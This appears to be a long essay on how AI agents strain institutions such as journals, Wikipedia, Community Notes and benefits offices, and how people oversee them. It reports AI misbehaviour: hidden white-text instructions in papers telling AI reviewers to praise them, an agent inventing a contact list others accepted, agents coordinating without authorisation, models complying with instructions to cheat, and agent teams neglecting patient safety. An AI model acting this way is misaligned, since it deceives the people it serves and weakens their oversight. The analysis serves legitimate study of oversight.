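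Citizens learn of automated decisions by letter and have to appeal the mistaken ones. The best-documented example is Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in the mid-2010s. It used simple arithmetic instead of AI, taking a person's yearly income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. The government demanded money back from more than 400,000 people, many of whom had to find years-old payslips to prove it wrong. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

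An agent that could assemble the payslips and draft an appeal would have helped these people a great deal. It would also have produced a surge of appeals, which the agency might well have called flooding. If a government responded to such a surge by charging fees, it would lose the quickest available sign that its rule was wrong.

### More voices, or the same few sentences

Optimists argue that public bodies have always heard from too few people because reading, translating and summarising were expensive. Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) offers the hypothesis that language models can translate between groups who now work separately, such as the people in a meeting and the experts who model the same problem. It suggests testing this on subjects such as food systems.

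The opposing argument is that AI makes people's views sound alike when they submit them, then filters those views again before they reach a decision. Habermolt is evidence for the first claim. The Habermas Machine is evidence against the second, since its revised statements gave minorities more weight than their numbers alone would have. The two systems differ in many ways, but probably the most important difference is that people read the Habermas Machine's drafts and objected to them, while Habermolt's users were mostly absent. If so, the loss of differences between people's views depends less on whether AI writes the text than on whether the people it describes can object before anyone acts on it.

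A public body can also check a summariser with little effort by having staff read a random sample of the submissions in full. If 20,000 people write in and staff read 200 letters, a point that 1 percent of people make has an 87 percent chance of appearing in the sample. The missing kerb, which only one person mentioned, has a 1 percent chance. A model that reads every letter could do better than the staff at finding such facts, provided someone asks it for unusual comments as well as common ones.

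## Encyclopedias, fact-checking and science with AI contributors

Encyclopedias, fact-checking services and scientific journals keep what people contribute, and later readers rely on it and add to it. Someone has to write each contribution, someone else has to check it, and readers have to find and fix the errors that get through. Slow writing used to limit how much there was to check. An agent can now write an article in minutes, but a volunteer may still need an hour to find out whether its sources support it.

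### When submissions double

In a hypothetical example, a journal receives 100 papers a month, 30 of them with a serious flaw, and publishes every paper in which its reviewers find no flaw. The reviewers have 300 hours a month, or three hours per paper, and catch 80 percent of the flawed papers. If every hour of reading uncovers the same share of the remaining flaws, halving the time per paper lowers the share they catch to 55 percent.

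| Papers submitted per month | Flawed papers among them | Hours per paper | Flawed papers published | Share of published papers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 3 | 6 | 8% |
| 200, of the same quality as before | 60 | 1.5 | 27 | 16% |
| 200, with 60 of the extra 100 flawed | 90 | 1.5 | 40 | 27% |

When submissions double, the number of flawed papers published each month more than quadruples, from six to 27, even if the quality of submissions stays the same. If readers expose five flawed papers a month, the number left unexposed grows by 22 a month instead of one. The journal could keep giving each paper three hours of review, but 100 papers a month would then join a queue, and after a year a new paper would wait a year for its reviewers.

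AI can also speed up checking. If it let reviewers find twice as much per hour, the 16 percent would fall back to 8, but the 27 percent would fall only to 14, because faster reading doesn't change who submits.

### Wikipedia's bots

Software has edited Wikipedia almost from the start. In 2002 a program called Rambot created some 30,000 articles about American towns and counties from census tables. Most bots since then have done maintenance, such as repairing dead links, archiving old discussions and undoing vandalism.

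On the English Wikipedia, anyone who wants to run a bot applies to the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers. The application describes the exact task and how fast the bot will edit. Other editors comment, and the group usually asks for a short trial, often about 50 edits, which anyone can inspect. An approved bot has its own labelled account and a named operator, who needs new approval before giving it a different kind of task. If the bot malfunctions, an administrator can block it at once.

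This procedure examines bots one at a time, so it can miss what they do to each other. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova, Ruth García-Gavilanes, Luciano Floridi and Taha Yasseri counted how often bots undid one another's edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times over the decade, while the average person undid other people's edits three times. Bots made far more edits than people, so only a small share of their edits was undone by other bots. Many of these conflicts involved links between articles on the same subject in different languages. If a German article matched two French ones, two bots could each keep restoring a different link for years without anyone noticing.

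Most of this history probably wasn't conflict, although Yasseri and colleagues still cite it as an illustration of lasting conflict between software agents. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker examined such reverts later in 2017 and found that nearly all were routine housekeeping. When editors rename a page, for example, one bot points old links to the new name, and if the editors change their minds, another bot points the links back. The second edit undoes the first, but both bots worked as intended. The disputes over language links mostly ended in 2013 without anyone having to build more cooperative bots, when Wikipedia moved those links into a central database and the bots no longer had separate copies to maintain.

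Agents built on language models fit the approval procedure badly. A trial of 50 edits is good evidence about a program that keeps doing the same thing, but much weaker evidence about an agent like TomWikiAssist, which picked its own subjects and whose operator could replace its model overnight. An operator could ask for approval of one narrow task, but would then give up most of what makes an agent different from a bot.

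The editors' first strict rule on AI-written text dealt with carelessness. In August 2025 they let administrators delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had read the model's output, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or a reference to a book that doesn't exist. The March 2026 guideline goes further and rules out machine-generated articles even when someone has read them. It is harder to enforce because a well-checked article has no such signs, and an editor who flags an article for its style alone will sometimes accuse a person who writes that way.

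### Notes that both sides accept

Community Notes is the system with which the social network X corrects misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A plain average of the ratings would let the larger political camp win, so X uses a formula that separates a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side:

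predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Software searches for the values that best fit all the ratings at once. It estimates each rater's viewpoint from whom they have agreed with before, without data on who is on the left or the right. In practice, negative values correspond to the left and positive ones to the right.

Suppose the overall average is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Ninety raters on the left call one note helpful, and ten on the right call it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings exactly with a slant of −0.5 and a score of 0. A second note is rated helpful by 80 percent of each side and unhelpful by the rest, so it gets a slant of 0 and a score of 0.3. The first note would win a plain vote, by 90 percent to 80, but the second scores higher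 under the formula. X displays a note below the post once its score passes a threshold. The formula also pulls every score towards zero, and it takes many ratings to overcome that pull, so a late note may not pass the threshold because too few people are still reading the post.

Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to run AI writers for Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) set out the rule that both people and AI may write notes, but only people may rate them. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues at SpaceXAI, which runs the system, explain how new AI writers are admitted. Each one submits 50 practice notes, nearly all of which must have working links and contain no abuse. Another model also estimates whether raters would find that the notes address the post's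 claim without adding opinion.

After that, the writer's daily allowance depends on its "hit rate", the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. Human writers, who have no such quota, would have a hit rate of about 1.4 percent. The rule rations raters' limited attention by giving more of it to writers with higher hit rates.

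### How AI notes have done

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones, but timing explains at least part of that gap because AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. Where a post had both kinds of note, about two thirds of the human notes came first, and the median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes.

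Individual ratings favoured the AI notes. Politically neutral raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, even though X labels AI notes, so any prejudice against machines was too weak to cancel the advantage. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three political groups, the advantage was about 0.10 on the left and in the middle but only about 0.01 on the right. Their conclusion that AI notes did better across the political spectrum is therefore less well supported for the right. Among raters who rated every note on a post, AI notes had an average score of 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically clear difference.

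In June 2026, X's own AI writer wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X displayed, but used only 22 percent of the ratings. This is partly because a model checks each note's first ratings and can withdraw the note after three if it seems bound to fail.

Miller and colleagues describe these notes as an addition to human work, because the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 percent in the first year of AI writers. A rough calculation suggests that AI notes also replaced some human ones. If X's writer still supplied 52 percent of the notes at the end of that year, people supplied at most 48 percent of a total 1.86 times as large as before, so human notes would have fallen by at least a tenth (0.48 × 1.86 ≈ 0.89). The 52 and 86 percent figures come from different months, and volunteers may have left for other reasons. But someone who finds a decent note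 already in place presumably won't write another.

AI-written notes save volunteers effort, unless those who stop writing also stop watching for new cases. On 30 percent of the posts with a displayed note, no AI had proposed one. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), which describes an AI that writes notes about American election rumours, suggests why people are still necessary. Many government websites block automated visitors, and officials often explain an incident on social media pages that the bot can't open. The bot then has to wait for a journalist to repeat what a person could already have read. It also can't phone a polling station to ask what happened.

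Readers don't always see the facts that fact-checkers find. After a claim spread that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, people and AI writers both submitted corrections, but none gained enough agreement for X to display it. Ratings measure whether people on both sides accept a note, which is related to its accuracy but not the same. X also trains its AI writer on what raters liked in the past, and such a writer can increase the share of its notes that are displayed by avoiding divisive subjects.

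### More papers on fewer subjects

The best-known study of AI's effect on research was published in *Nature* in 2026 by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans. They examined 41 million natural science papers and identified those that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure the range of topics, the researchers mapped the papers so that similar ones lay close together. The AI papers covered a range almost 5 percent narrower than an equal number of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 percent less than usual.

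This is probably because AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws people to the same well-documented problems. Fully connected groups in the search experiments similarly converged on the first good solution they found. Some of the threefold gain in output may not be due to AI, because ambitious scientists with large laboratories may have been more likely to adopt it. Most of the papers also used older machine learning, such as image classifiers, so the study is weak evidence about agents that choose their own questions.

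Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that researchers who seemed to have started writing with language models then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, a site for sharing papers before peer review. They also found that sophisticated prose was no longer a reliable clue for reviewers. It went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among papers written with it.

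The number of papers has since grown much faster. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers led to nearly 9,000 requests for help from staff and volunteer moderators. arXiv's first response resembled Wikipedia's. Authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unmistakable signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). That rule punishes only careless authors, but on 1 October arXiv also limited everyone to two submissions a month and three under consideration at a time.

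Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 papers in October. October has one more day than September, though, so the daily number rose by only about 1 percent, from 1,345 to 1,360. Growth had averaged about 3 percent a month over the previous two years, but one month can't show whether the cap caused the slowdown. An astronomy blogger, telescoper (2026), pointed out that a team can get around the cap by taking turns submitting, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper and not to its other authors.

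Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the limit because it ties the amount of science that enters the record to moderators' time rather than to how much science people are doing. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight may legitimately have more than two results a month. This is a fair criticism of a permanent rule, but Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while the site improves its moderation. Counting rejected papers towards the limit is sensible, because a careless submission then uses up a place that a good one could have had.

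### AI as a reviewer

Reviewers began using AI before most conferences had rules for it. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that AI helped write at least 15.8 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores, and borderline papers that received such a review were about five percentage points more likely to be accepted.

A year later the same conference ran a randomised trial with more than 20,000 reviews, in which an AI system pointed out vague or mistaken comments to reviewers, who could ignore it. Of the reviewers who received this advice, 27 percent revised their reviews, and independent readers preferred the revised versions. The share of papers accepted didn't change noticeably. The advice therefore made reviews more useful to authors, but the trial provided no evidence that it made decisions more accurate.

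Conferences have since given AI a more visible part. According to its *Experimental Program* for 2026, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors AI comments before they submitted. AISTATS, a statistics and machine-learning conference, scheduled an AI review for its 2027 authors alongside the usual ones. Gary King and Steven Worthington go further, at least in the title of their October 2026 working paper, where they claim that AI reviews "dominate" human ones.

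Even an excellent AI reviewer has two weaknesses. Reviews from the same model share its errors, and authors can write papers to influence its review. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 arXiv papers containing hidden instructions, some in white text on a white page, for AI readers to review the paper favourably.

### STOC changes its rules

Even correct papers can cause problems for a conference. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, which covers the 2027 conference, describes authors who use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. Researchers also go to conferences to learn from one another, and they learn little from a speaker who can't answer basic questions about a proof.

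Submissions had already risen sharply at other conferences, most of all at ICLR, where they went from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. STOC had received about 800 in each of the two previous years. Its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and many more if it did nothing. In early November, STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions. If each paper needs three reports and the 99 committee members write them all, each member would write about 50 reports, compared with about 24 for 800 papers. In practice, members pass many papers on to outside experts, whose time is also limited.

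| New rule for 2027 | Purpose | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Each author may appear on at most five papers | Fewer submissions | Doesn't stop a thousand newcomers with one paper each |
| Reviewers see the authors' names | Authors stand behind their work, and conflicts of interest are easier to spot | Well-known names may get an easier hearing |
| All submissions are public | Authors finish their papers first, and reviewers can use AI without leaking secrets | Rivals can read unfinished or rejected ideas |
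| An author explains the paper in a 20 to 30 minute video | Evidence that somebody understands it | A good speaker can learn a script |
| Everyone may use AI but must disclose it | Better papers and faster checking | Nobody can verify a denial |

Good evidence supports the worry about names. In a 2017 experiment at another computer science conference, reviewers who could see who had written a paper were more likely than reviewers who couldn't to recommend papers from famous authors and top universities.

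The video requirement is the most original of these rules. AI has made proofs easy to produce, but a video explaining a proof is still hard to make without understanding it. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and watching all 1,665 would take about 700 hours. Yet STOC's video instructions let them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A correct and important result could be rejected because its author is nervous or speaks little English. Ten minutes of live questions would test understanding better, though they would be harder to arrange for so many papers.

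A paper without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn, so the number under review may be well below 1,665. The size of the drop would be worth publishing because it would give a first idea of how many authors couldn't explain their papers or didn't think it worth half an hour.

STOC's call for papers also requires every author to be human. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announces the same combination for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The conference banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will now accept it if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it. Wikipedia moved in the opposite direction in the same year, probably because conference authors use their real names and put their careers at risk, while a Wikipedia editor may be using a pseudonymous account created that day.

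### Paying for reviews with reviews

Rules like these ration a fixed supply of reviews. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* proposes that journals for research agents make the supply grow with demand. Operators would earn credits when their agents write adequate reviews or make editorial decisions, and spend them to submit papers. If a paper needs three reviews and each review earns one credit, a submission should require three credits. An operator who submits ten papers then has to provide 30 reviews, so the journal can't run short of reviewers however many papers arrive.

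Törnberg expects operators to exploit this, mainly by submitting superficial reviews. He proposes reviewing the reviews as well. Checking every review would double the work, from three reviewing jobs per paper to six, and no one would check the checkers. Checking one review in ten adds much less work, but the penalty then has to be severe. If a worthless review earns one credit and has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the reviewer gains on average unless they lose more than nine credits when caught.

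He also foresees collusion, in which operators approve one another's work. Assigning reviewers at random from different operators would make that harder, as long as one person can't register as ten operators. Third, he warns that credits may keep newcomers out. This problem would be worse than he suggests in a journal for both people and agents. A doctoral student would have to spend several days reviewing before submitting a first paper, while an agent could do the same reviews in minutes. The number of reviews would keep up with the number of papers, but the system would no longer discourage operators of agents from submitting too many.

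Törnberg would also separate two judgments that journals usually make together: whether the evidence supports a claim and whether the claim matters. Journals with limited pages had to consider both, so sound but unexciting work, such as a failed attempt to repeat an experiment, often went unpublished. Without that limit, a journal could publish everything sound and use importance only to rank it. PLOS ONE has published on roughly this principle since 2006. The principle suits an archive better than a conference like STOC, which has room for only so many talks. It also leaves readers scarce instead of pages. With more than a thousand new papers a day, a sound paper at the bottom of the ranking has hardly any readers to find its mistakes.

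Publication would be provisional in such a journal, as it is on Wikipedia. The journal would keep a record that a paper appeared, but could change the standing of its claims and would link them to later work. If 50 papers relied on a result that turned out to be wrong, they could all carry a warning the same day. Törnberg concedes that this invites pointless challenges, which somebody has to sort from the serious ones.

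Törnberg has built a prototype called MoltJournal, which accepts papers from research agents through a software interface. Agents can read its rules, every decision goes into a public log, and each agent has a lasting operator who answers for it. The journal also records which model produced each contribution, so that editors can look for reviewers built on other models. So far, the prototype shows that such rules can be written down and run. Törnberg has reported no results, and he has a stake in the project.

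He does propose an experiment to get them. Two matched populations of agents would do the same research, one in a journal with credits and one in a journal where reviewing is voluntary, and the researchers would plant known errors in some of the manuscripts. They should count how many planted errors reviewers at each journal catch per paper, since credits could easily double the number of reviews without improving that figure.

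## Human oversight of mixed institutions

Wikipedia approves bots one at a time, and companies usually test AI agents the same way, before each one starts work. These tests can show that an agent does its own job properly. Overseeing an institution also requires people to notice what its agents do together, stop them if necessary and repair any damage.

### Why checking each agent is not enough

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price an out-of-print biology textbook. One program kept its price just below the other seller's. The other charged about 27 percent more than its rival, perhaps because its owner didn't have the book and would have had to buy it from that rival first. Each rule was sensible on its own, but together they raised both prices by about 27 percent per round, enough to take a $100 book past $20 million in 52 rounds. The biologist Michael Eisen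 eventually found the book on sale for $23,698,655.93, according to *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026).

Two programs can each pass inspection and still cause harm together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. Better records won't identify the agent at fault in such cases, because no single agent is at fault. They recommend testing agents together, in the arrangement they will work in and over many rounds, because these faults take time to develop. They acknowledge that such tests are expensive and still much simpler than real use.

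When agents share files, they can also come to accept one agent's mistake as fact. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents running on several companies' models share a chat and file system. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, while the agents were planning an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the mistake from spreading.

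Competition can undermine good behaviour too. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, with Harry Law, 2026) describes a hypothetical fleet of 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten bring home the catch. Fewer will turn back next time unless someone enforces the rule. Similarly, agents that respect a limit could lose business to agents that don't.

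Agents may also coordinate when nobody wants them to. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* recounts that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing coordinated without authorisation and pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

### Where people can intervene

A person can oversee a group of agents from several positions, and each suits a different kind of failure.

| Position | What the person does | Failures the person can catch | Failures the person will probably miss |
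|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Decides on each action before it takes effect | Single mistakes, including irreversible ones | Harm that builds up over many actions |
| Gatekeeper | Controls what information, money and permissions pass in and out | Leaks, unauthorised purchases, false statements to outsiders | Faults that don't show at the gate |
| Sampler | Reads a random selection of finished work | Faults that affect many cases | Rare errors, and harm already done |
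| Specialist | Decides the hard cases that agents refer upward | Errors in cases where the agents are unsure | Confident mistakes |

Approving every action gives a person the most control, but it soon takes too much time. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, estimates that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and wants governments to outlaw large swarms. The number is an opinion, and the limit depends on how often the agents act and how long a person needs to judge each action. One person could approve the purchases of 50 agents that each buy something once a week, but couldn't follow one agent that trades every second.

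Research on all-human or all-AI groups has largely overlooked gatekeepers, but Hemmatian and colleagues expect them to become central in mixed ones. A gatekeeper who handles all contact with the agents can slow everyone down. Fixed rules can take over some of the gatekeeper's work. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's assistant for a flight to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent in an ordinary sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the assistant had to enter the departure airport and class of travel in a form, the booking could not go ahead until someone supplied them.

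Referral saves the most work, but it depends on agents recognising which cases are hard. In Kota's experiment on settling prediction markets, the errors that got through were the ones where all the models agreed with high confidence. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend sending a case to a person when the agent is unsure, and also when the case is new, irreversible or has serious consequences.

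None of these four people would notice a harm that is visible only across many decisions. If lending agents reject nearly everyone in one district, each for a defensible reason, the approver, the sampler and the specialist will all see defensible rejections. Somebody also has to track overall results, such as the share of loans approved in each district.

### Two hundred reviews a day

Suppose agents in a benefits office make 20,000 decisions a day, and staff review a random 200 of them and recognise every error in that sample.

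| Kind of error | Wrong decisions per day | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes in 1% of cases | 200 | 2 | 87% |
| A shared fault that affects many cases | 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| A shared fault that affects a few unusual cases | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |

Sampling is a poor way to correct scattered mistakes, since staff would find about two and miss the other 198. It does show roughly how common mistakes are. If staff find two mistakes in 200 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent. After a month of reviews, 40 mistakes in 4,000 cases would narrow the range to between 0.7 and 1.4 percent.

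The large shared fault is almost certain to appear in the sample. But if staff read the sample at the end of the day, 1,000 people will already have received a wrong decision. If they review each selected case as soon as the agent decides it, they will on average see the first faulty one after about 100 people have been affected, and they may need to see several before they recognise a pattern. The office could also hold every decision for a day, which would prevent the harm but make 20,000 people wait.

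Staff would have an 87 percent chance of noticing the small fault within ten working days, but by then 200 people would have received wrong decisions. Staff could find it sooner by reviewing more of the unusual cases. If each day's 20 errors all fall in a group of 100 such cases, reading 20 of them should reveal about four errors.

The office can also combine sampling with referral. It could use 150 of its 200 daily reviews for cases that the agents refer and still have a 92 percent chance of catching the large shared fault with the other 50, chosen at random. Having people approve all 20,000 cases would take a staff of 100, since one person can review 200 in an eight-hour day at 2.4 minutes per case.

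### Review as a formality

All these figures rest on the optimistic assumption that reviewers recognise every error. Reid and colleagues describe how people come to trust automated results and stop forming their own view of a case, and how repeated requests for approval make them less attentive until they approve by reflex. Reviewers may eventually lose the skill to judge the work at all, so an office can still have very little oversight even if it assigns a reviewer to every decision.

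Managers can test for this by adding cases with known errors to the queue. If reviewers catch only six out of ten planted errors, they would catch about 1.2 of the two scattered mistakes in the daily sample on average. Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing what reviewers catch at their normal pace with what they catch when they have enough time. The planted cases must not lead to real decisions, and they work best if reviewers can't tell them from ordinary ones.

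Reid and colleagues propose a limit on each reviewer's workload. When the queue exceeds it, the office has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. They also recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that staff keep the skill they need to judge the rest. Reviewers who can only approve an agent's actions aren't really supervising it, so they also need the power to stop the agent and reverse what it has done.

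Formal approval by a person is starting to carry less weight in law. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. A bank employee's signature is therefore not enough to avoid the EU's rules on automated decisions. Human review may also be unfair to the reviewer. In experiments on AI-assisted lending, people held a human decision-maker more responsible for a bad outcome when that person had worked with AI than when they had worked with another human. A reviewer who has no time to check decisions may mainly serve to take the blame for bad ones.

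### When each agent leaves safety to the others

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people are slower to help in an emergency when they believe others could help. This diffusion of responsibility seems to occur in teams of AI agents too. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents running on the same model across 12 tasks, and found that the teams could behave less ethically (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

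In the main experiment, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

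One experiment compared software written by a single agent with software written by a team, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 or less with the two weakest models. The pattern changed in a second task, a news recommender that could attract more views by promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. An operator therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

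Another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. The researchers then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage these behaviours explained.

| Arrangement | Additional sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | The same, after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
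|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically clear) | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, assigned to make the whole program safe and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, hardly affected testing but seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement in both tasks. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole program. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible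 for safety did not reliably help either.

The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good for the sepsis task but weaker for the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The model that read the transcripts had each run's outcome, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The study also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, but a hospital might reasonably prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases. All the agents were versions of Claude and no people took part, so the results are only indirect evidence about mixed teams.

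Putting one agent in charge hardly helped with the group orders in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, but the safety lead was responsible for examining the complete result and could change it. A mixed institution could give this role to a person. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a similar arrangement in ten consulting projects, with an ethics lead who was outside the chain of command and had authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, this arrangement alone gave the team's proposals a higher ethics score than a single agent's.

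### Asking a machine to cheat

Sometimes the problem is the person instructing the AI. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In several, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

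About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. The share fell to 75 percent when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, and to 50 percent when they chose example data for it to learn from. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only 15 percent were honest. The last figure somewhat understates their honesty, because moving the dial even one notch towards profit counted as dishonest. Still, people seem to find it easier to ask for a profitable result than to spell out the lie that produces it.

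People who wrote instructions in ordinary language were not clearly more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask other people, but the machines complied more often. Human assistants followed about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. AI models followed about 95 percent of them in the die-roll task and about 60 percent in a task about tax evasion. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction was the most effective remedy, while a general reminder about honesty made little difference to most of the models. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all long since replaced, so these percentages are not a guide to current models.

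Employees provide informal oversight when they refuse improper orders. If a fraud needs the help of three clerks, and each independently agrees 40 percent of the time, it goes ahead about 6 percent of the time. With three agents that each comply 95 percent of the time, it goes ahead about 86 percent of the time if they decide independently, and more often if they are copies that respond alike. An institution that replaces clerks with agents should therefore test whether the agents refuse such orders, and record the instructions people give them. Köbis and colleagues also recommend avoiding controls that let people claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction.

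### Institutional alignment

Evans and colleagues call for institutional alignment that includes mutual checks between AI systems. They want governments to have AI systems with explicit values, such as transparency and due process, to check the AI systems of companies and other branches of government. A labour department's system might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's system might assess whether an agency's risk scores are constitutional. Companies' systems would check the government's in return. Evans and colleagues argue that without AI systems of their own, financial regulators would have to use spreadsheets to fight collusion between AI traders.

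Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* is more specific about rules. It proposes seven principles drawn from research on human institutions and warns of ways they could fail.

| Principle | What it means in practice | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Whoever benefits from the institution also does a share of the work that keeps it going | Participants do the work superficially |
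| Accountable authority | Those who judge others must give reasons, and an independent body can overturn their decisions | Judges conform in order to keep their positions |
| Separate functions | Different procedures handle decisions that could distort one another, such as whether a finding is sound and whether it matters | The parts are harder to coordinate |
| Independent perspectives | Judges come from different operators and model families, and record their views before seeing anyone else's | Different models still share errors |
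| Criticism and correction | The institution rewards people and agents for finding errors, and revises its records | Pointless challenges take up time |
| Human direction | People set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose how to pursue the goals | Agents neglect whatever the goals don't measure |
| Learning | The institution tests its own rules and changes those that don't work | Rules that work separately fail in combination |

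The principles can conflict. For example, public records make it easier to hold agents to account, but they can also help agents coordinate in unauthorised ways. Törnberg presents the principles as proposals to test, since agents may not respond to incentives as people do. Experiments could show whether agents keep to the goals they are given, but not whether those goals are legitimate.

When AI checks AI, the checker may share the faults of what it checks. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Suppose the benefits office has a second model decide all 20,000 cases again and flags every disagreement. If the second model is also wrong in half of the 200 cases with scattered errors, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 percent of that half, the check will miss 60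 errors and flag 140, compared with the two that staff would find by sampling. But if the second model is also wrong in 1 percent of the cases that the agents got right, it will raise 198 false alarms, leaving staff with 338 flagged cases to sort through.

The 1,000 cases with a shared fault are the main danger, because a similar model may repeat all of those errors and flag none. Staff who check a random sample would still be almost certain to see the fault. AI checks and human sampling are therefore worth combining, since AI can read every case and people are more likely to notice a mistake that the models share. People can share the fault too, if they have learned from the same misleading guidance.

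### Identifiers and copies

An institution can enforce its rules only if it can tell which agent acted and who is responsible for that agent. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate, lasting identifier for each running copy of an agent, linked to a named person who oversees it. An identifier for the model isn't enough, because copies of the same model can act differently. Agents also shouldn't use an employee's password or share an account, since the record would then identify the wrong person or nobody.

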